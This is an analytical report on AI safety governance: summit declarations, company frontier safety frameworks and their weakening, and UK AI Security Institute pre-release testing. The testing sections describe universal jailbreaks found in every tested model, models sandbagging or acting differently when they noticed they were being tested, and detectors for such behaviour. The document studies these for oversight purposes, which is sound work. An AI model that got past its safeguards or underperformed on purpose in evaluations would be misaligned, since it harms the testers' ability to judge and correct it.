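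The case for the wider agenda is that the first summit reflected the worries of a few rich countries. Most governments have no frontier developer, and their more immediate concern is whether their citizens can afford to use AI or will lose work to it. New Delhi was the first summit in the Global South, and about three times as many countries endorsed its declaration as had signed Bletchley's. The Week presented this as India broadening the focus to economic growth and social inclusion. The Bletchley signatories had already welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. Some of the added topics also bear on safety. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, which a developer testing mainly in English could miss.

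Both sides have a point. More signatures make a declaration more representative, but they put little extra pressure on frontier developers, because most of the governments that joined have no such company under their jurisdiction. Agreement between the United States and China to say anything about severe risk, as they did in 2023, probably matters more for changing models. India's hosting doesn't explain the loss of that agreement, because risk had already slipped down the agenda in Paris. A forum of nearly 90 governments could still be useful if they later wanted a treaty.

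Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The second priority returns safety to the agenda, at least in wording. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as its delegate, and plans to consult governments, companies and researchers beforehand. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, as Swissinfo (2026) reported.

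### What companies promised in New Delhi

A separate set of company pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, accompanied the declaration. DGA Group named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI as signatories. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* also listed the Indian participants BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

The companies made two commitments. One was to produce anonymised, aggregated evidence of how people use AI, so that governments could study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. This required no change to the models and was hardly new for the largest signatories. Anthropic had been publishing such data since early 2025 through its Economic Index, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT use later that year.

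The second commitment was to strengthen the evaluation of models across languages and cultural contexts. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called it the first of its kind and credited years of research and advocacy for it. This commitment could more plausibly lead to changes in a model, because a company that found its safeguards failing in Hindi or Swahili could retrain the model or improve its filters. But a company could also keep the commitment by evaluating its models without fixing the problems it found. The signatories do not appear to have attributed any specific change in a model to the commitment so far. OpenAI had already published a test of its models in Indian languages some months before the summit.

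### The international scientific report

The countries at Bletchley Park also agreed to support a report on the state of the science, as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) recorded. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, the British institute provides the secretariat, and 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated experts to advise on it. The report is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An interim version came out in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

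The International AI Safety Report surveys what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, how well the known methods of reducing them work, and where scientists disagree. It is written for policymakers and contains no instructions for developers. Nobody seems to have traced a change in a particular model to the report, and such a link would be surprising, since the leading companies usually know more about their own models than they could learn from a published survey. It is more likely to affect models indirectly. A legislator or a testing institute might take a risk more seriously after reading it and then press a developer to act, though that would be hard to trace.

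### The network of institutes

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to link their testing bodies. The resulting network had ten members when it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described Britain's institute as the only well-resourced one and credited it with leading or co-leading much of the network's activity.

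The members' first joint test used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Several institutes ran the same kinds of test on it, covering general knowledge, faithfulness to a given text and performance in different languages, and found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise tested the safeguards of two more models, from Mistral and Google, in ten languages. A third, in 2025, dealt with AI agents.

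These exercises were mainly about learning how to test, which is useful because a developer can dismiss a finding that another laboratory cannot reproduce. But the first two used models whose weights were already public, so the developers could at most have improved a later version, and they do not appear to have credited the network with any such improvement. The documented fixes, such as OpenAI's to ChatGPT Agent, came from individual institutes working directly with a company. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name.

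### The G7 code and the OECD's reporting scheme

The G7 group of rich democracies agreed the Hiroshima code of conduct under Japan's presidency, two days before the Bletchley summit. The code became part of the summit process at Seoul, where the leaders said they would keep supporting its use. It lists eleven voluntary actions for organisations developing advanced AI, including assessing risks throughout a model's life, reporting its capabilities and limitations, protecting it against theft and marking AI-generated content. Companies that had made similar promises to the White House three months earlier could follow large parts of the code without doing anything new.

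For over a year there was no common way to tell who was following it. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary reporting scheme. Participants answer a standard questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. It released the first 20 reports that April, from organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

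When companies answer the same questions, readers can compare them more easily and notice gaps in one company's answers. This could push a company to adopt a practice, such as outside testing, that its competitors already report. But the companies write their own answers, and they can answer most of the questions by describing what they already do. No developer is known to have added a safeguard because of the questionnaire.

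## The company commitments made at Seoul in 2024

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Ten were North American, including all the leading US developers, and the rest came from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. xAI also signed, though it had never signed the White House pledges. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state in advance which test results would make the company stop developing or deploying a model, which the White House pledges had not specified.

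### What the companies promised

The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments grouped under three outcomes.

The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. They agreed to assess a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training, which is earlier than the White House pledges required. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they had chosen them and give examples. They would describe their safeguards for keeping risks below the thresholds and what they would do if a model crossed one. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold.

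The other two outcomes concern accountability and transparency. Companies would assign staff and resources to this work, publish how they were doing it, share the more sensitive details with their home governments and explain how outsiders were involved. A separate paragraph repeats the substance of the eight White House commitments.

The promise not to deploy is the strongest in any of the pledges from this period, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Governments contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate". Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. The text defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so companies that trail the leaders can avoid the commitments much as they could avoid the White House pledges.

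### Who published a framework, and when

By 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the UK government had added four more companies to the list: the American firms Magic and Nvidia, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

| Framework | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | |
| Published between Seoul and Paris | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Magic |
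| Draft at the Paris deadline, final in August 2025 | xAI | |
| Published by spring 2025 | | Nvidia |
| Partial | IBM, Samsung | |
| None found | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Nine of the original 16 companies had a finished framework by the deadline, including three that had one before they signed. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is the source for the partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not covered severe risks, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices such as phones.

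Counting published documents is a lenient test of compliance. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked each signatory against the full wording of the commitments a week after the Paris summit and found that most had missed at least one component. It named Meta among them, although Meta had published its document on time.

The list of companies with published frameworks has barely changed since, and METR counted the same 12 in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no public framework more than a year after the deadline. Mistral may have an unpublished one, since it signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which companies give regulators a framework. There is no sign that the other four have published one since. Of the companies with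 published frameworks, Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of theirs into practice, while the institute listed implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

### From a test to a release decision

Under a safety framework, if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place before going further. Anthropic's handling of biological weapons risk in 2025, under its Responsible Scaling Policy, is a well-documented example.

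The company first tests what the model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes three of the tests Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One was an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do at a task with the model's help. Another tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and the third was a set of questions about laboratory biology.

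Anthropic then compares the results with a threshold. Here the threshold was whether the model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

Anthropic's policy did not allow it to release a model that crossed the threshold without a set of safeguards called ASL-3. It had published its plans for these in October 2024. Classifiers would screen users' questions and the model's answers as they were written. Other systems would review conversations afterwards, and staff would patch newly discovered ways round the safeguards. Customers with a legitimate need, such as safety testers, could get looser settings after vetting. A second group of measures would protect the model's weights from theft.

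The comparison with the threshold proved to be the hard part. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but that passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In May 2025 the company therefore activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that a model had reached the threshold.

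Other companies use different thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology applies if a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. In its 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

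The choice of baseline can decide the outcome. If a competitor has already released an open-weight model that gives novices the same help, Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enables anything. OpenAI could not, because its baseline is fixed at 2021. The amount of harm that counts also varies. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figure is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion.

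### Who sets the rules and who applies them

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company; an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind them | The company |
| Who decides on a release | Company leadership, with board approval of the risk report in some cases | Company leadership, which can override the advisory group | Company leadership; unclear whether any other body can stop a release |
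| Who may change the rules | The company | The company | The company |

Anthropic gives others the most say. Members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The trust and the board must both approve a risk report when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by how little risk its model adds to what competitors are already doing. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of these reports and approve the choice of reviewers. But neither the trust nor any government chooses the thresholds, and no company needs a government's consent to rewrite its framework.

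### How independent graders scored the frameworks

For SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion, giving a supporting quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

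Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, because most used words such as "severe" without any way to measure them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The study also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" when describing major steps such as pausing development.

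These scores are low, but the standard is demanding. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accepted that low scores might be natural in such a young field. Their more telling result is that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Like Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House pledges, these scores cover only what companies wrote down.

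The Future of Life Institute instead gave seven outside experts a file of evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June 2026, and averaged their letter grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Z.ai and Alibaba had no framework but still got a D-, a grade the institute attributed largely to Chinese regulation. The experts could weight the evidence as they liked, so a small difference between two grades means little. The similar ranking at the top is not strong confirmation of SaferAI's results, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence.

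The companies' central promise at Seoul was to halt development or deployment if necessary. In December 2025, METR's comparison of 12 published frameworks found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other six frameworks did not fully cover the promise.

### The retreat from promises to pause

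Even those six included exceptions, usually tied to what competitors did. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI added a clause that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

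Anthropic's change drew the most attention because its promise had seemed the firmest. Its original policy of September 2023, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. The policy had an exception from the start, and Williams and Freund traced how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The second, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

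Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the language that implied a pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others, such as keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry, such as protecting model weights against theft by the most capable states. Under the previous version, Anthropic would start from strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors fell short. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

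Anthropic gave several reasons. It said its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to convince others that a danger had arrived, and that the US government had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. It also said that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for later models, citing a RAND report that judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would no longer be able to do safety research. Williams and Freund reported another reason, which was that burdensome thresholds gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached them.

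In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it describes as public but non-binding. Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite negatively but came to see it more positively, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. They still worried that a report of unacceptable risk would cause less alarm than a pause, and that other companies would follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments without also becoming more transparent.

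The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could reply that the text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, and that it explained its changes at length. But that provision covers how a company keeps risks below its thresholds, and reading it as permission to go ahead when the company can't do so would be a stretch. Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy by 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but one revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Another stated explicitly that the company could still choose to pause even where the policy did not require it.

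Anthropic had already loosened its security standard, with less notice, on 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3. It narrowed the range of thieves that its security measures had to stop. The measures had never had to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a standard just before having to meet it.

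### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google already had a framework when it signed at Seoul, so the dispute over its conduct in 2025 was about reporting. On 25 March it publicly released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model's limitations and safety tests. Google said it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card in mid-April, and critics noted that the card did not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. A longer version, published at the end of April, included results from tests for dangerous capabilities.

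On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to commit to dates for publishing its safety evaluations, and to state which governments and outside bodies had tested each model and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

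The reply addressed whether testing had taken place, but much of the complaint was about when the public could read the results. The Seoul text favours Google on timing more than the lawmakers acknowledged, because signatories agreed to assess a model before deploying it and to report its capabilities and limitations publicly, but they set no deadline for the report and did not define deployment. The lawmakers had the stronger argument about the purpose of the commitments, because members of the public were using the model for about a month before they could see how Google had tested it for severe risks, and labelling it "experimental" did not reduce those risks. Google is not known to have changed the model because of the letter.

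### Chinese signatories and China's own pledge

None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, has published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the strongest Chinese models, never signed the commitments.

In 2024, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories undertake to define realistic "safety risk baselines", evaluate how reliable their models are in fields such as health care and finance, run regular security tests, and assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". A baseline could work much like a Seoul threshold, but the companies have not published frameworks showing where they set theirs or what they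 would do if a model crossed one. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a release stays within a company's baselines.

Chinese developers work under binding national rules that limit what they can release, and a company that answers to a regulator has less need for a voluntary framework to show that it is responsible. The institute's reviewers were unconvinced that following these rules was an adequate plan for extreme risks, and called full reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". They found Z.ai more open than other Chinese developers. It answered the institute's survey, and its chief executive signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

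### Models that a framework changed

The clearest change that a company has attributed to its framework is Anthropic's adoption of its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic stated that it developed its classifiers for blocking dangerous content "in order to comply" with the standard. This is the company's own account, but the order of events supports it. Anthropic already had the rule in place when it published a plan in October 2024, and it activated the safeguards seven months later. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached its framework's "High" threshold for biology and added the required safeguards, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies changed the safeguards around a model without cancelling a release.

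It is less clear that the Seoul commitments deserve the credit. Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted frameworks in 2023. Companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft wrote theirs because of the pledge, but none of these is publicly known to have delayed or withheld a model because its framework required it. Seoul may have made it more awkward for the early adopters to abandon their frameworks, but they still loosened the terms.

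Some of the most prominent restrictions came from outside the frameworks. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos, its strongest model for cyber work, in spring 2026. Its policy probably did not require this, since Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations two months earlier.

A longer delay followed in November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough. He said it had also limited staff use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to the release, which Anthropic could extend in January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported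 that the company had also pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks. If so, this is a rare case of a developer slowing training for safety.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy played any part in the pause. Eleven days earlier, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief relaying a Financial Times report, stated that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the company's measures as "voluntary and unilateral" first steps towards legislation that he wanted Congress to pass. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause nine months earlier, and it was now pausing, apparently by choice.

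## Model testing by the UK AI Security Institute

Under every company's safety framework, the developer judges whether its own model is dangerous. AISI provides a second opinion, often before release. It is a research organisation inside a government department and reports having over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It receives £66 million a year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the government's total backing at £360 million and reported that CAISI would get about $10 million in 2026. On these figures, AISI's annual budget is almost nine times CAISI's.

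### No legal power to demand a model

No act of Parliament gives AISI powers over developers. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, MPs from three parties on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release or disclosure of incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that a company will act when it disagrees with AISI about a model's safety. No British body can restrict or halt a deployment on safety grounds.

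A new law would only partly solve this, because most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but a company might then choose not to launch the model in Britain. Smith (2026) reported in October, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the government had tabled a clause allowing it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

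For now, AISI depends on offering companies something useful. Its staff can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack, and companies can cite its independent tests when customers or politicians ask about safety.

### How an evaluation runs

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute tested models in its first year, and some details have probably changed since. Staff look for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, partly by estimating how much computation went into training them. Before a model arrives, they write the tests, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, because a developer close to launch is unlikely to wait while they design experiments.

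**Negotiating access.** AISI then needs the company's agreement. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by AISI's director at the time, listed a research partnership with Google DeepMind and government memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that included commitments to work with AISI. Microsoft reached an agreement with AISI in May 2026. Such documents state an intention to cooperate, but the two sides still have to settle which version of a model AISI will get and when. To protect commercial secrets, AISI gives each company and each test a code name and limits access to a named group of staff.

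AISI asks for the model that customers will use and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch the other safeguards on and off and train the model further, but it does not always get all of this. AISI acknowledged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public overview of its results, that it often could not train the models it tested. Developers usually let AISI use a model remotely and keep the weights themselves. The model may also change between the test and the launch. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy", but it is unclear how similar the proxy would have to be to the released model.

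AISI described several tiers of testing as an ideal it was working towards. The quickest tests are automated and take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results suggest a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two on manual work. The most thorough testing uses full teams of experts, sometimes with trials on human volunteers, and can take several weeks. A developer that allows only ten days in effect rules out the most thorough tests, regardless of the automated results.

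Many of the automated tests are questions on subjects such as laboratory biology. A second AI model marks the answers using a rubric written by specialists, and AISI checks its marking against human experts. In other tests the model carries out a task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network and retrieving a hidden piece of text. These tests are easy to repeat but show only roughly how much a model could help a real attacker. Expert red-teamers get closer to real use by working with the model directly, but they cover fewer subjects and usually try each scenario once.

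Uplift trials with volunteers are the slowest method and probably the most informative. In one trial, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus as a group that had only the internet.

AISI aims to give developers its findings before they launch a model. It does not reveal its full methods, and it wants guarantees that developers will not log the tests, since a developer that had the questions could train its next model on them. AISI considers the science of testing too young for it to certify a model as safe, so its tests have no pass mark that could block a release.

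For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly with the government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now publishes some results for named models, including its cyber results for GPT-5.5. It still withholds details of its most sensitive tests, and outsiders can rarely compare what it told a developer with what the developer did.

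### What each form of access can show

| Access | What it lets testers do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the model as a customer would | How easily someone could get harmful help from the product |
| Version without safeguards | Ask for harmful help without refusals | What an attacker could gain by defeating the safeguards |
| Further training | Train the model on a chosen task | Whether it has abilities that ordinary questions miss |
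| Written reasoning | Read the steps behind an answer | Whether a failure looks honest or deliberate |
| Weights | Study and alter the model's internal workings | Whether its internal activity shows signs of deception, and how easily others could remove its safeguards |

If a model refuses a question about a pathogen, a tester with only the public interface cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters because someone else may find a way past the safeguards. AISI therefore needs a version without safeguards to test what the model can do, and the public version to test how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

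Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model might be unable to do a task or might be "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming in a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging, although a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. Because written reasoning may not reveal everything, AISI has also trained detectors on models' internal activity. The detectors worked well on small models but less well on a larger one doing a complicated task, so even a tester with access to a model's weights could miss sandbagging.

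Developers can also show testers how their safeguards work. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI showed AISI the design of its monitoring system, its internal policy on biological content and the reasoning of its monitoring models. This helped AISI find weaknesses faster than an outsider could, so a criminal might have taken much longer to find them.

### The first pre-release tests

In April 2024, most of the leading developers were reportedly not giving AISI early access to their models. That month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Two months later, Anthropic announced that AISI had tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart.

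The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. They examined its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development. The American team gave it 40 public cyber challenges, of which it solved 32.5%, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. The testers routinely got past its safeguards with methods that were already public. In December the institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of the same challenges, including three in cryptography that none of the comparison models had solved.

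The institutes published both reports after the models had gone on sale, and neither finding is known to have delayed a release. Anthropic's framework did not require stronger safeguards for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the company had judged the model to be below its threshold for help with weapons. AISI could show that the safeguards were weak, but Anthropic decided whether they were strong enough for that model.

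### The Frontier AI Trends Report

By December 2025, when it published the Trends Report, AISI had tested more than 30 systems. Its testers had found a "universal jailbreak" in every one, a way past the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. Jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

The report's best-known figure is a roughly 40-fold increase in the expert effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, based on two systems released six months apart. Defeating the first took ten minutes with a weakness that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours because the tester had to develop a new method. AISI named neither system, and they may have come from different developers, so the figure does not show that any one company improved its safeguards by that much.

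The seven-hour result also applies only to biological misuse, one of the areas companies defend most heavily. AISI often found the same model's safeguards much easier to bypass on other subjects, and basic, widely available methods were enough to bypass those of some recent systems. Seven hours is not long for a determined group with the right skills, although AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

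AISI found that more capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributed the differences mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences. If that is right, outside pressure on companies could strengthen safeguards.

Meanwhile, the models behind the safeguards were becoming more dangerous. The best models completed half of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, and by 2026 AISI found that it was doubling every few months.

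### Repairs after AISI findings

The documented changes are all to safeguards, including those OpenAI reported making after AISI's work on biological misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak that its detection systems missed, and that it had restructured its safeguards in response rather than patching only that vulnerability. Anthropic was describing its work with both AISI and CAISI and did not specify which had found the jailbreak.

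AISI's own account partly supports the companies' account. Beaumont wrote that testing with the two companies had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and that AISI had helped to fix critical ones. He did not describe the fixes, so the details of what changed come only from the companies. Outsiders have had little means of checking whether a particular fix worked.

Even so, AISI's testing probably made some models harder to misuse. Its findings were specific, and the companies described particular responses to them. The 40-fold figure is much weaker evidence of AISI's influence. AISI credited that progress to new layers of protection at several companies and to faster fixes, and only some of those fixes can have followed its own reports.

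No AISI finding is known to have delayed or stopped a release. GPT-5 is the clearest example of a company releasing a model despite such a finding. OpenAI's safety report, published at the model's launch in August 2025, disclosed that one of AISI's jailbreaks got past every layer of protection and that the company was still patching it. OpenAI added that anyone developing the same method would have triggered numerous alerts and eventually lost their account. That may be a good reason to accept the risk, but OpenAI made that judgement itself.

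Anthropic is not known to have based its restriction of Mythos in April 2026 on AISI's test results. According to The Star, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to test the model. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model and the restriction, though it may have shared results privately before then. Anthropic attributed its November pause to its own classifiers.

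Outsiders would struggle to spot a short delay, because companies rarely announce launch dates far in advance. A test might also work without delaying a launch, if the developer fixes the fault quickly enough to keep to its schedule.

### The dispute over access in autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, to a restricted group of approved partners. AISI had not tested it, and its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time that AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations"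 and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

The reason emerged more than three weeks later, on weaker evidence. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. Politico's sources were an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

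A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The American official said that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Nobody has published the date of the request, so it remains uncertain whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of it.

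The companies had reason to take the request seriously, even though it was not an order. In June the US government had imposed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, which cut off foreign users.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. According to the newspaper's account, as summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it privately. Trump's representatives, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

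Narayan said publicly the next day that AISI would keep its pre-release access and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models but cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). It is unclear whether AISI now receives models at the same time as US agencies or has to wait for them to finish.

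Testing did resume. In December AISI reported on its tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had introduced in November.

The dispute shows that AISI's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. Before it, the main worry had been that a developer might refuse to cooperate. Anthropic had worked with AISI for more than two years but withheld Mythos 5.1, apparently at the US government's request, and Britain's only recourse was diplomacy. The dispute does not show that the model was unsafe, or that nobody outside Anthropic had tested it.

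### Open-weight models and developers who do not take part

AISI can test an open-weight model once it is released, but by then the developer can no longer fix or withdraw the copies people have downloaded. If the developer gave AISI the model before publishing the weights, a bad result might persuade the company to change it or keep it private. The leading Chinese developers are not known to give AISI this early access. If a company keeps its weights private but does not cooperate, AISI can test the model only after release, as an ordinary customer would.

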